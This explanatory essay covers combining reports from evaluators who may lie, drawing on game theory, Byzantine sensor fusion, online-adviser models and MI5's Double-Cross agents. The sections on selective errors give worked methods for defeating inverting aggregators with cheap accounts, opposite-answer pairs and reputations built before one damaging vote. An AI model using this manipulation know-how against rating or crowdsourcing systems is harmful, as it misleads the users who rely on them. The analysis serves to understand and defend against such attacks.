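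w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) = (4 − 1.6)/(5 − 3.2) = 1.33,

so the second forecaster's weight is −0.33. The combined forecast has an error of 0.89 degrees, compared with 1 degree for the first forecaster alone.

The second forecaster tends to make the same mistakes as the first, only larger. If the first predicts 10 degrees and the second predicts 13, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is 1.33 × 10 − 0.33 × 13, or 9 degrees. The second forecaster's weight is negative whenever the correlation is higher than σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 here. But the second forecaster isn't an anti-expert, because if we had only their prediction, we should accept 13.

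Such weights are also sensitive to errors in the estimated correlation. If the true correlation were 0.4, the same weights would give an error of 1.23 degrees, which is worse than ignoring the second forecaster.

Shapley and Grofman describe a similar effect with yes-or-no votes. In their example, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one. The other two are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other. Any given voter is therefore right 60% of the time, and the majority is right 81% of the time. But a unanimous vote must be wrong, because it includes the voter who is always wrong. The group is therefore right 82% of the time if it follows two-to-one majorities and reverses unanimous votes.

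## Why a liar who expects to be reversed mixes truth with lies

BLADE and the weighted vote of Park and Lee make good use of liars who never change their behavior. A liar who cares about the outcome would stop lying once the aggregator inverted the lies, but the aggregator would then learn to take the reports at face value again, which would make lying worthwhile again. In game theory, the best strategy for such a liar is often to tell the truth some of the time.

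### Follow or reverse

The simplest version has two players, a sender who knows the answer and a receiver who must act on it. In *Enjoy the Silence*, Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) study a game in which a computer picks payoff table A or B with equal probability and shows only the sender which it picked. The sender tells the receiver that the table is A or B, and the receiver picks one of two actions. If the action suits the actual table, the receiver gets 5 and the sender gets 1. Otherwise the receiver gets 1 and the sender gets 5. The sender can lie or tell the truth, and the receiver can follow the message or reverse it, so there are four possible results.

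| | Receiver follows | Receiver reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | Receiver 5, sender 1 | Receiver 1, sender 5 |
| Sender lies | Receiver 1, sender 5 | Receiver 5, sender 1 |

If the sender always lies, the receiver should always reverse the message. But then the sender should tell the truth. The receiver should then follow the message, and the sender should go back to lying, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

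Suppose instead that the sender tells the truth with probability t. The receiver then earns 1 + 4t on average by following and 5 − 4t by reversing. If t is 3/4, the receiver follows and earns 4, which leaves the sender with 2. If t is 1/4, the receiver reverses, and the payoffs are again 4 and 2. Lying three times out of four is therefore as bad for the sender as telling the truth three times out of four. The sender does best when t is 1/2, because following and reversing then both give each player 3. The receiver should likewise follow half the time, since a sender could exploit any other rate.

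This is the game's equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The message "A" is then equally likely whichever table the computer picked, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The sender can also achieve this without tossing a coin by saying "A" every time, which is true half the time and tells the receiver nothing. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) uses the standard term "babbling" for any strategy in which the messages don't depend on the facts. A receiver who hears babbling should choose whatever looked best before the message arrived.

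The result depends on the sender and receiver having completely opposed interests. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz cite an earlier finding by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that the receiver learns less from the sender's messages as their preferences move apart, so a sender who shares some of the receiver's goals can still be informative.

Real people come fairly close to the prediction. In the experiment, with students at Maastricht University, senders could also pay a small fee to stay silent. Their messages were true 51.7% of the time when the fee was 0.1 and 53.9% when it was 0.5. Only the second figure differs significantly from half, and even then each message carries only about 0.004 bits of information. Senders stayed silent about 10% of the time, although a purely selfish sender would never pay to do so. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz think many senders disliked lying.

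One group of participants was more honest than the averages suggest. In another version, receivers could cancel both players' payoffs after seeing what had happened. Participants who usually canceled the payoffs when they had believed a lie were truthful in 77% to 88% of their own messages, compared with 51% to 52% for everyone else. A receiver who could recognize the honest group should follow its messages and ignore everyone else's.

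A sender who expects the receiver to reverse can also deceive by telling the truth. In Sutter's *Deception through telling the truth?!* (2007), each of 285 senders told a receiver which of two options would pay the receiver more. In three versions of the game, 25%, 28% and 32% of senders told the truth while expecting the receiver to choose the other option, which paid the sender more. Some of them might have been honest but expected not to be believed, so Sutter also had teams play the game and recorded their discussions. These showed that most of the truthful teams did intend to deceive.

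The plan usually failed, because receivers followed about 72% of the messages. In the version where senders had the most to gain, 59% of the messages were lies, so receivers would have done better to reverse them all. But the receivers didn't know the payoffs, so they couldn't tell they were in that version.

### Twenty sensors, eight of them dishonest

An aggregator with many evaluators can compare their reports, which gives a liar another reason to be careful. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) studies a network of sensors, or nodes, that all observe the same thing. ("Byzantine" is the usual term in computer science for a participant that might send false information.) For example, the nodes might check whether each of several radio frequencies is free. A computer called the fusion center collects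 their yes-or-no reports on a batch of observations and decides about the whole batch at once.

The main simulations have 20 nodes, each of which misjudges 10% of what it observes. Honest nodes report their judgments. Dishonest nodes reverse each judgment with the same fixed flip probability. A node that always lies is therefore wrong in 90% of its reports, and one that lies half the time is wrong in 50%.

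The center's best rule considers every possible sequence of true states. If a node's reports match a proposed sequence in k of m observations, their probability is

(1−ε)ᵏ εᵐ⁻ᵏ if the node is honest, and (1−δ)ᵏ δᵐ⁻ᵏ if it is dishonest,

where ε is an honest node's error rate and δ is a dishonest one's. The center multiplies these probabilities over the nodes, adds up the results for every possible set of dishonest nodes, and picks the sequence with the highest total. With ten observations and eight dishonest nodes, that means 1,024 sequences and 125,970 sets, although Abrardo and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids listing all the sets.

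Like log-odds weights, this rule inverts reports automatically. Suppose a node matches the true sequence in only one of ten observations. A constant liar is about 43 million times as likely as an honest node to produce those reports, so the center effectively counts them as evidence for the opposite states.

But the center can't calculate δ without knowing the flip probability, which the liars choose. Abrardo and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game. The center guesses the flip probability and uses that guess in its rule, while the liars choose the real one without knowing the guess. The liars try to maximize the number of errors, and the center tries to minimize it. Both choose from 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1, since a liar who flips less than half the time would give the center useful reports.

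The table shows errors per 10,000 decisions when the center knows that exactly eight of the 20 nodes are dishonest and decides on ten observations at a time.

| Liars' flip probability | Center assumes 0.5 | Center assumes 0.6 | Center assumes 0.8 | Center assumes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 71.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

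A center that assumes constant lying makes no errors against constant liars, because it identifies them and reverses their reports, which makes the liars as useful as honest nodes. A majority vote of the 12 honest nodes alone would make about 3 errors per 10,000 decisions, and a vote of 20 honest nodes would make about 0.04. By always lying, the eight liars would therefore cut the center's errors by a factor of about 75.

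The same center makes 71 errors if the liars flip only half the time. It assumes that every node is wrong either 10% or 90% of the time, but these liars are wrong half the time. About 17% of the time, such a node matches the truth in at least seven of ten observations by chance. On those reports alone, it looks at least 6,561 times as likely to be honest as to be a constant liar, so the center trusts it. Another 17% of the time, the node matches three or fewer, and the center inverts its reports. In both cases, the center gives a lot of weight to noise.

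A center that assumes half-time lying gives no weight to a node it has identified as a liar. It makes about four errors against half-time liars and five against constant ones, so neither strategy hurts it much. The honest nodes alone would make three errors, so half-time lying does little more damage than removing the eight liars from the network. For the liars, that is still much better than helping the center.

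No single pair of choices in the table is stable. If the liars always chose to flip half the time, the center should assume a flip probability of 0.5. The liars would then do better by flipping every time, which causes 5.2 errors per 10,000 instead of 4.0. But if the center expected that and assumed 0.6, flipping every time would cause only 0.5 errors per 10,000. At the equilibrium, the liars flip half the time with probability 0.921 and every time with probability 0.079. The center assumes 0.5 with probability 0.771 and 0.6 with probability 0.229. It makes 4.1 errors per 10,000 on average, and neither side can do better by changing its own probabilities.

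Simpler rules do much worse. In the same network, a plain majority vote makes about 1,260 errors per 10,000, a method that discards suspicious nodes makes 28, and one that gives them less weight makes about 10. The liars' best attack against all three is to flip every time, because mixing in some truth helps only against an aggregator that can invert.

### When the center can't find the liars

Constant lying can still be the best attack on the optimal rule if the center can't tell which nodes are lying. How easily it can tell depends on the number of observations and on what it knows about the number of liars. The next table gives the liars' best strategy in a network of 20 nodes and the resulting error rate.

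| What the center knows | 4 observations | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Each node is dishonest with probability 40% | Always flip: 19.2% | Always flip: 18.7% |
| Fewer than half are dishonest | Always flip: 2.1% | Always flip (60%) or half the time (40%): 0.07% |
| Exactly nine are dishonest | Always flip: 5.5% | Either, about equally often: 0.16% |
| Exactly eight are dishonest | Always flip (82%) or half the time (18%): 0.4% | Half the time (92%) or always flip (8%): 0.04% |
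| Exactly six are dishonest | Half the time: 0.04% | Half the time: 0.01% |

The top row looks very different from the others, even though eight nodes are dishonest there on average. This is because the number of liars varies, with more than ten in about 12.8% of batches and exactly ten in 11.7%. When constant liars outnumber honest nodes, the center calculates that the smaller group is more likely to be lying, so it inverts the honest reports and gets nearly everything wrong. When there are exactly ten liars, it can only guess which group to believe. These batches alone would produce an error rate of about 18.6% (12.8% plus half of 11.7%), almost all of the 18.7% in the simulation.

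This is the missing-sign problem again, so six more observations hardly help. If the center knows that there are exactly eight liars, that knowledge serves as the anchor. It rules out the mirror image, in which the group of 12 would be the liars.

*Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, considers a center that knows the flip probability and uses ten observations from ten nodes. If the center knows only that each node is dishonest with probability 40%, constant lying causes errors in 26.6% of decisions, and lying half the time causes errors in 1.8%. If it knows that exactly four nodes are dishonest, the error rates are 0.11% for constant lying and 1.0% for lying half the time. Knowing the exact number of dishonest nodes changes the best attack from constant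 lying to lying half the time.

The result for six dishonest nodes is a little less certain than the table suggests. Abrardo and colleagues conclude that flipping half the time is the nodes' best choice whatever the center assumes. But with ten observations and a center that assumes a flipping rate of 0.5, constant lying causes slightly more errors in their simulation, 1.5 per 10,000 compared with 1.2 for lying half the time. The difference is small enough to be simulation noise, and it matters little to the center, which is right more than 99.9% of the time either way.

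Longer batches make liars easier to find, so beyond some length liars should stop lying constantly. The optimal rule takes too long to compute for large batches, but Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2017) developed a much faster approximation in *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks*. They tested it on batches of 5 to 20 observations with 20 nodes, 45% of them dishonest, that each misjudge 15% of observations. When successive states were strongly correlated, as when a busy radio channel tends to stay busy, always flipping was the liars' better choice for batches of up to 13 observations, and flipping half the time was better for longer ones. When the states were independent, the switch came at about 10.

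The correlation probably delays the switch because random flips disturb the pattern of states. If a channel is busy for five observations and then free for five, a constant liar reports free for five and then busy for five, which also changes only once. A liar that flips half its reports at random usually reports several changes, so it is easier to recognize.

The number 13 depends on the number of nodes, their error rate and the share of liars, so it isn't a general threshold. The setup is also somewhat unclear. The 2017 paper describes the 45% as each node's independent probability of being dishonest, but also equates it with nine nodes. If the number of liars varied, they would make up at least half the network quite often, and constant lying would cause many errors however long the batch was. But Abrardo and colleagues report that the center almost cancels the constant liars' attack with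 30 observations, so their simulations probably kept the liars in the minority.

### Decisions on one item at a time

A center that has to decide after a single observation can't compare records. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) analyze this case in *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, for large networks in which a fraction α of the nodes is dishonest. If α is below one half, the most damaging attack is to flip every report. If α is one half or more, the liars can make each possible report equally likely whatever the true state is, so the center learns nothing from the reports.

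To make the reports useless, dishonest nodes must choose their probabilities of flipping a "yes" and a "no" so that the two add up to 1/α, where α is the fraction of nodes that are dishonest. If 80% of the nodes are dishonest, they can flip each verdict with probability 62.5%. Half of all reports (80% of 62.5%) then differ from what the nodes observed. If they flipped every time, 80% of reports would differ, and a center that knew this could reverse every report. When liars are a large majority, they therefore have to tell the truth quite often to keep the reports useless.

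The best attack can also be to flip only one of the two verdicts. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (Kailkhura, Han and colleagues, 2013) considers liars who don't know how the center combines reports and so try to make each report wrong as often as possible. Suppose a signal is present 95% of the time and each node judges correctly 90% of the time. When a node concludes that the signal is absent, it is mistaken about 68% of the time, because absence is rare. The liar therefore does best to leave that verdict alone and flip only "present". It then reports "absent" every time, which is babbling again, so its J is zero and a center that recognized the strategy would ignore its reports.

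### Advisers whose past ratings can be checked

Online buyers often face the same problem with reviewers, some of whom may work for a seller. A common worry is that a dishonest reviewer will rate honestly to gain trust and then start lying, which researchers call a camouflage attack. *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2016) compares this attack with every other possible pattern of truth and lies.

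In Wang and colleagues' model, an adviser observes whether each of n sellers is good or bad, with both equally likely, and rates them one by one. The adviser is honest with probability p. A dishonest adviser can base each decision to lie on everything it has done so far. Information leakage is the number of bits the user learns about what the adviser really observed. An adviser known to be honest leaks one bit per rating. An attack is more harmful when it leaks less.

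Some users never find out whether a rating was true. For them, each rating stands alone, and all that matters is how often ratings are true on average. If a dishonest adviser tells the truth with probability a, a rating is true with probability p + (1−p)a. Setting this to one half gives

a = (1−2p) / (2(1−p)).

If 20% of advisers are honest, the dishonest ones can make the ratings reveal nothing by telling the truth 37.5% of the time, because ratings are then correct half the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). Kailkhura and colleagues found the same strategy for sensors, but expressed it in terms of the dishonest share. If exactly half the advisers are honest, the required truth rate is zero, so the others should always lie. If more than half are honest, the rate would have to be negative, so the ratings always reveal some information, and always lying is still the most harmful attack.

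Other users can check each rating before they receive the next one, for instance by buying from the seller. The adviser's past behavior helps them interpret its next rating. Advisers can hide everything from such a user only if all 2ⁿ possible patterns of truth and lies over n ratings are equally likely. But honest advisers always produce the same pattern, n truths in a row, so this works only if the share of honest advisers, p, is at most 1/2ⁿ. For the attack to work over five ratings, no more than one adviser in 32 can be honest, and over ten, no more than one in 1,024. Checking therefore strongly protects users against an attack that makes ratings completely useless.

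If there are more honest advisers than that, the most harmful attack makes every pattern except n truths in a row equally likely. With five ratings, that leaves 31 patterns, and 15 of them start with the truth, so the dishonest adviser tells the truth on the first rating with probability 15/31, or 48%. If it hasn't lied yet, it tells the truth with probability 47% on the second rating, 43% on the third, 33% on the fourth and zero on the fifth. Once it has lied, it tells the truth half the time. These probabilities don't depend on how many advisers are honest.

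The total leakage to a user who checks is n, the number of ratings, minus the entropy (uncertainty) of the pattern of truth and lies. Suppose 80% of advisers are honest and each adviser gives five ratings. If the others always lie, there are only two possible patterns, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Their entropy is 0.72 bits, so the ratings leak 5 − 0.72 = 4.28 bits. The most harmful attack spreads the 20% evenly over the 31 patterns that contain at least one lie. This adds 0.2 × log₂ 31, or 0.99 bits, of entropy and reduces the leakage to 3.29 bits.

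| Dishonest advisers' strategy | Leakage to users who can't check | Leakage to users who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lie five times | 1.39 bits | 4.28 bits |
| Tell the truth twice, then lie three times | 2.83 bits | 4.28 bits |
| Most harmful attack on users who check | 2.60 bits | 3.29 bits |

Even under that attack, the user still gets most of the information the honest advisers provide. If the user knew from the start which advisers were honest, and learned nothing from the others, the average leakage would be 80% of five bits, or 4 bits. It is 3.29 bits instead, mostly because the user has to find out which advisers are honest.

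The table also shows why a liar gains so little in this model by pretending to be honest at first. A user who can't check never notices the honest start, so the two true ratings give away information without earning extra trust. For a user who can check, the honest start only postpones the uncertainty. If dishonest advisers always lie, the first rating leaks 0.28 bits. Checking it reveals whether the adviser is a liar, and the other four then leak one bit each, since the user inverts them if necessary. If dishonest advisers lie only on the fifth rating, the first four leak one bit each and the fifth leaks 0.28. The total is 4.28 bits in both cases, and Wang and colleagues show that it stays the same no matter when the adviser starts lying, as long as the adviser lies at some point.

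They also consider users who can check ratings but sometimes get the answer wrong. For two ratings, hiding everything from these users requires the same strategy, and has the same limit of one honest adviser in four, as hiding everything from users who check perfectly. This holds for any check that isn't right exactly half the time. The result offers limited reassurance, because a check that is right 51% of the time would reveal only a tiny amount. In numerical searches with two and five ratings, the most harmful attack never started with the truth more than half the time.

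The argument against camouflage also assumes that users know what share of advisers is honest and what strategy the others follow, including when they will start lying. A real buyer usually knows neither. Someone who judges an adviser only by its track record would trust it fully after four correct ratings and have no reason to doubt the fifth. The result is therefore best read as a limit on what camouflage can achieve against a well-informed user, and it is weak evidence about the ordinary buyers whom such attacks target.

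### Every item counts the same

All these models give every item equal weight when adding up errors or bits. The sensors use one flip probability for a whole batch, so they can't concentrate false reports on the observations that matter most. Abrardo and colleagues suggest in both their 2015 game paper and their 2017 paper that future work should let dishonest nodes do something similar, by flipping only where a false report is likely to change the center's decision. Wang and colleagues' advisers can vary their behavior from one rating to the next, but the measure of harm gives no advantage to corrupting one rating over another.

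In the example with five ratings, suppose the first four are about $10 purchases and the fifth is about a $10,000 one. If dishonest advisers always lie, a user who checks knows by the fifth rating which advisers' ratings to reverse, and can judge the expensive seller as well as the adviser can. If dishonest advisers lie only on the fifth rating, the first four ratings don't reveal who they are. Following the fifth rating is still the best policy, but it is false 20% of the time. The leakage is 4.28 bits in both cases, but lying only on the fifth rating puts $10,000 at risk, compared with $10 for always lying.

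## How selective errors buy influence

An adviser can also put the $10,000 at risk while telling the truth about the expensive seller. If the user reverses the ratings of exposed liars, the adviser can lie about the four cheap sellers first, so that the user reverses the true rating of the expensive one and makes the wrong choice. The lies are selective errors, which are deliberate errors on some items meant to change how people interpret a verdict on another.

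### Two truthful votes

Suppose an aggregator weights each evaluator by the log-odds of its accuracy, which it estimates from past answers plus one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. Nine honest evaluators with long records are right 70% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.85. Two attackers have each answered 50 low-stakes items, all wrong, so each has an estimated accuracy of 1/52 and a weight of −3.93.

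Then an important true claim comes up. All nine honest evaluators vote "true", which adds 7.63 to the total. The two attackers also vote "true", but the aggregator subtracts 7.86 for their votes. The total is −0.24, so the aggregator concludes "false" even though all 11 evaluators voted "true". Neither attacker lied about this claim, so anyone who checks the votes to explain the mistake will find nothing wrong with them.

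Two attackers barely succeed here, because a total of −0.24 still leaves "true" with a probability of 44%. A third would make the aggregator assign 98.5% probability to the wrong answer. But the honest evaluators are unanimously right only 4% of the time, and a single attacker can overturn most of their narrower majorities. Adding one attacker who always votes truthfully on the items that matter raises the share of claims judged wrongly from 10%, with the nine honest evaluators alone, to 54%.

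The next table shows how many past errors the attackers need to overturn a unanimous correct vote.

| Attackers | Past errors each | Past errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 |

The total falls because each further error adds less to the size of an account's weight. The second error adds 0.41, and the fiftieth adds only 0.02. If accounts are easy to open, an attacker should therefore use many accounts with short records. The aggregator also treats the accounts as independent, although one person may control them all.

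The attackers lose some of this influence when they use it, if the aggregator later learns the right answer. Each attacker then has one right answer and 50 wrong ones, and its weight shrinks from −3.93 to −3.24. The two attackers can no longer overturn a unanimous vote, though they can still overturn a vote of eight to one. Each needs another 51 errors to get back to −3.93.

An aggregator that never receives the right answer is more vulnerable. If it scores evaluators by how often they agree with the combined vote, as Park and Lee's method does, it will record the attackers' true votes as two more errors. It will also record an error for each of the nine honest evaluators, so the next attack will be slightly easier.

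### What inversion adds

Inversion makes the weakness easier to exploit but does not cause it. The attackers could have done the same damage without inversion by answering the 50 low-stakes items correctly. Each attacker would then have had a weight of +3.93, and two false votes on the important claim would have produced the same total of −0.24. Clipping, which sets negative weights to zero, therefore stops the attack that uses errors but not the one that uses a record of correct answers.

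Clipping and inversion differ most in how they treat a liar after it has been exposed. Under clipping, an account with 50 wrong answers has no influence. It needs 51 right answers to regain any, and 2,600 to reach a weight of +3.93. Under inversion, the same account already has a weight of −3.93, which the attacker can use on the next item.

Inversion also doubles the number of lucky records an attacker can use. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know any of the answers opens 1,024 accounts and has them guess on eight yes-or-no items. About four accounts will get all eight right and have a weight of +2.2 each, and about four will get all eight wrong and have a weight of −2.2 each. The attacker can abandon the rest, have the four positive accounts vote for the wrong answer and the four negative accounts vote for the right one, and push the total the wrong way by 17.6. Under clipping, only the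 four positive accounts count, for a push of 8.8. Either push is enough to overturn the nine honest evaluators, but with inversion the attacker could get a push of 8.8 with half as many accounts.

These weights are far too large for lucky guessers. An aggregator that allowed for the fact that most accounts were guessing would estimate their accuracy to be much closer to 50%.

A third weakness involves pairs of accounts that always give opposite answers. If one gets six of eight items right, the other gets two right, so their weights are +0.85 and −0.85. On the item that matters, the first account votes for the wrong answer and the second for the right one. Both votes push the aggregator toward the wrong answer, because the second account's negative weight reverses its vote. The accounts still disagree, as they always have, so their behavior looks unchanged. A duplicate-account check based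 on identical answers will also miss them.

After guessing on eight items, such a pair has an average combined push of 0.93. This is more than the 0.85 of an honest evaluator who is right 70% of the time, even though the pair's guesses contain no information. Under clipping, the average would be 0.47. The attacker still has to find out which account in each pair is ahead, which is easy if the platform publishes track records.

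### When being wrong is cheap

Being reliably wrong on yes-or-no questions takes as much knowledge as being reliably right, so an attacker saves no effort by building a bad record rather than a good one. Questions with obvious answers make both kinds of record equally easy to build.

Answering obvious questions wrongly can also give an attacker less influence than it seems to. Suppose an attacker says "true" to 50 claims that are all false. An aggregator that estimates sensitivity and specificity separately, with the same imaginary answers, gets a specificity of 1/52. It has no data on the attacker's sensitivity, so it uses one half. The attacker's next "true" then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which is weak evidence against the claim. The attacker's first "false" would have a ratio of 26 in favor of the claim. So the attacker can make a false claim look true by calling it false, but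 can do little to make a true claim look false.

With four options, random guessing is wrong 75% of the time, so the weight formula has to allow for chance. If p is the evaluator's accuracy and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, the weight is ln(3p/(1−p)), which is zero for a guesser. An attacker with 50 wrong answers then has a weight of −2.8, while one with 50 right answers has +5.0. When there are several options, an attacker therefore gains more influence from a record of right answers than from a record of wrong ones.

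That changes if the attacker's errors follow a rule. The Dawid–Skene model, as Ibrahim and colleagues describe it, weighs each response by how likely that evaluator is to give it under each possible correct answer. Suppose questions have four options, and an attacker always names the option after the correct one, on 12 questions for each possible correct answer. If the aggregator adds one imaginary response for each option, it estimates that the attacker does this 13 times out of 16. If the correct answer to an important question is C, the attacker can truthfully say "C", and the aggregator will count this as evidence for B over C by 13 to 1. The attacker can steer the aggregator toward any answer it prefers by naming the option after that answer.

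Payment also affects how much a bad record costs to build. If a platform pays only for correct answers, an evaluator gives up earnings by answering wrongly. A platform that dismisses inaccurate workers removes bad records altogether. On many rating sites, accounts are free and nobody is paid, so a bad record costs no more than a good one.

### Building credit and spending it

Economists have studied for decades how people gain influence through an honest record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. Since only actions can demonstrate reliability, people gain by building a reputation for providing accurate and valuable information, and some eventually exploit it.

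Suppose the five purchases are four for $10 each followed by one for $10,000. A user who follows a true rating gains the price of the purchase, a user who follows a false one loses it, and a dishonest adviser gains whatever the user loses. Most advisers are honest, so the user follows a new adviser's ratings, checking each one before receiving the next. The table shows a dishonest adviser's total gain.

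| Adviser's ratings | User ignores exposed liars | User reverses exposed liars |
|---|---|---|
| Five lies | $10 | −$10,020 |
| Four truths, then a lie | $9,960 | $9,960 |
| Four lies, then a truth | $10 | $9,980 |

Starting honestly costs the adviser $40 and pays off if the last purchase is worth more than $50. Starting with lies is worth $20 more to an adviser whose user reverses the ratings, because the first lie succeeds before the user has any reason to reverse it. Once reversed, the other three lies help the user as much as true ratings would. Reversing therefore works very well against an adviser who always lies, but very badly against one who is waiting for the expensive purchase.

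A good record is evidence of honesty only if dishonest advisers often fail to produce one. Suppose half of all new advisers are honest. If the dishonest ones all start with four true ratings, an adviser with that record is still only 50% likely to be honest. If they instead lie at random half the time, four true ratings raise the probability to 94%. An attacker who starts with true ratings therefore gains more trust when other attackers lie early, because their lies make a truthful start stronger evidence of honesty.

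The attack also depends on who decides how much is at stake. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyzes repeated communication in which either the sender or the receiver controls the stakes. In the example with purchases, a user could start at $10 and at most double the amount each time. An adviser who tells the truth about purchases of $10, $20 and $40 and then lies about one of $80 gives up $70 to gain $80. The net gain is $10, the same as from lying immediately, however long the adviser waits. The user would reach $10,000 after ten doublings. But this schedule works only if the user can check every rating before the next purchase.

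### Gurus who are never quite found out

In the purchase example, one lie exposes an adviser, because honest advisers never make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to people whose private information is sometimes wrong, such as company insiders and market gurus. Because a false announcement from one of them might be an honest mistake, an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". According to the economist Gelsomini, such insiders profit by making a false announcement and trading on the mispricing it causes.

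Suppose investors are 80% sure that a guru is honest. They expect honest gurus to be right 70% of the time and dishonest ones, who sometimes lie, to be right 50% of the time. If the guru lies and the call proves wrong, they are still 71% sure that the guru is honest. Two right calls then raise this to 82%, slightly higher than before the lie. If investors expected honest gurus to always be right, one wrong call would reduce their confidence to zero, and no number of right calls could restore it.

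Rare lies are also hard to detect, even in a long track record. If a guru whose honest calls are wrong 30% of the time lies on one call in ten, the error rate rises only to 34%. It would take about 525 calls, or ten years of weekly calls, for the difference to reach two standard errors. The guru can choose to lie when the most money is at stake, and a simple count of right and wrong calls won't show that. The same lies would be much easier to detect from someone whose honest calls were wrong only 1% of the time, because they would raise the error rate to about 11%.

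People don't always trust a steady adviser as much as theory predicts. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (2026), Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa had participants guess whether a hidden pot was red or blue. In each round, an adviser drew balls from the pot and recommended a color. Some advisers wanted a correct guess, while others were paid whenever the participant guessed one particular color. Biases toward red and blue were equally common, so the advice was still right more often than not, and participants with no information of their own should always have followed it. They did so only about 75% of the time. They trusted the advice less when the adviser changed it or repeated it many times, and were more willing to follow an automated adviser.

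This suggests that an attacker with a suspiciously consistent history might have less influence over people than over an algorithm. But all the advice in the experiment was about one unchanging fact, and participants didn't learn whether the advice was right until the end. The experiment doesn't show how people would treat an adviser with a perfect record on many different questions.

Crowdsourcing researchers have also studied deliberate attacks. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) cites several papers on data poisoning, in which attackers submit false answers to corrupt the results. In its own model, dishonest experts can know the truth, see everyone else's reports and collude. But the model covers a single question and uses no track records, so nobody can build up influence beforehand. Regan, Kurve, Park and their colleagues tested simulated liars that did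 have track records, but those liars didn't save their most important vote for an item where it would do the most damage. These studies therefore don't show how well a selective-error attack would work on a real platform.

### The British double agents

During the Second World War, British intelligence gained Germany's trust and then exploited it. The Security Service, MI5, took control of German spies in Britain and decided what they reported to Germany. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is an official report on the operation, which Masterman wrote in 1945 after working on the operation for more than four years. He claims that MI5 effectively ran the German spy network in Britain from the fall of France in 1940 until British armies returned to France in 1944.

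The agents needed honest records before they could deceive anyone. Masterman writes that a lie would be believed only if it "rests on a firm foundation of previous truth". From January 1941, a committee met every week to decide which true information the agents could safely send. This was enough of a burden that in early 1942 the army command responsible for defending Britain asked whether it would be better to abandon the agents. MI5 judged how much the Germans trusted each agent from the Germans' questions, secret intelligence, and how much the Germans paid, which came to about £85,000 in total.

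The agents used most of this trust to deceive the Germans about the Normandy landings of June 6, 1944. They reported a large, partly fictional army group in southeast England, which suggested that the main attack would come near Calais. On June 9, the agent code-named Garbo reported that this army group had not taken part in the landings and concluded that Normandy was a diversion. According to Masterman, about seven German divisions that might have gone to Normandy stayed near Calais for two weeks. He was describing his own side's success, but captured German records support much of his account. A German map from May 1944 showed the fictional forces, and Field Marshal Rommel told one of his armies in June that the high command expected another big landing farther up the coast. How much the agents contributed is less clear, because dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic supported the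 same story.

Before the landings, the planners worried that the Germans might realize an agent was under British control, read his messages "in reverse" and discover the real target. This danger was greater in 1944 than earlier in the war, when a landing was possible in Norway, western France or the Mediterranean, and reversing a message about one would still have left several possibilities. By the spring of 1944, the Germans could tell that the attack would come somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. If they knew the British wanted them to expect it in the east of that area, they could conclude that it would come in the west.

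At one point the planners wanted to use only Garbo and his network. MI5 objected that they could suddenly lose even the most trusted agent, and they agreed that only the best agents would send the most important false reports. One of these agents was Brutus, a Polish officer whom the Germans had allowed to escape from prison to spy for them. The British had at first tried to keep him out of military deception because they feared the Germans expected him to change sides.

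The danger became real in early May 1944, when the Germans lured one of their own intelligence officers from Portugal to Germany. The National Archives identify him as Johann Jebsen, an anti-Nazi who worked for the British under the code name Artist. He knew that Dusko Popov, the agent code-named Tricycle, was also working for the British, and might reveal it under interrogation. MI5 had to stop using Tricycle about a month before the landings. Masterman thinks the invasion began before the Germans could work out what Jebsen's case meant for the other agents.

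The Germans kept trusting the agents after many false reports because they could explain the errors as honest mistakes, much as in Benabou and Laroque's model. When agents repeatedly reported preparations for an invasion of Norway that never came, the Germans could assume that the British had changed their plans or had fooled the agents with dummy landing craft. German officers also had personal reasons to believe their agents. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the historian Michael Howard, who wrote that officers in comfortable neutral cities felt they were earning their keep as long as they supplied some kind of information.

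The Germans tried a more complicated scheme with Meteor, a Yugoslav agent. They told him to confess to the British that he was a German spy and to let them control one set of his letters, while he secretly wrote another set with different inks and addresses. The Germans would then have known that the first set came from the British, and could have compared it with the second. But Meteor told the British everything, so they controlled both sets.

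In 1941 MI5 also deliberately mishandled a double agent, a Belgian seaman code-named Scruffy, so that the Germans would notice. They were meant to conclude that the British were bad at running double agents and that the more convincing agents must be genuine. The Germans didn't notice, and MI5 dropped the case. This failure shows how risky it would have been to send the truth about Normandy through an apparently exposed agent in the hope that the Germans would believe the opposite. If they still trusted him, he would have given away the invasion. An attacker that knows its own track record and an aggregator's formula doesn't face this uncertainty, because it can calculate whether its next vote will count for or against the answer it gives.

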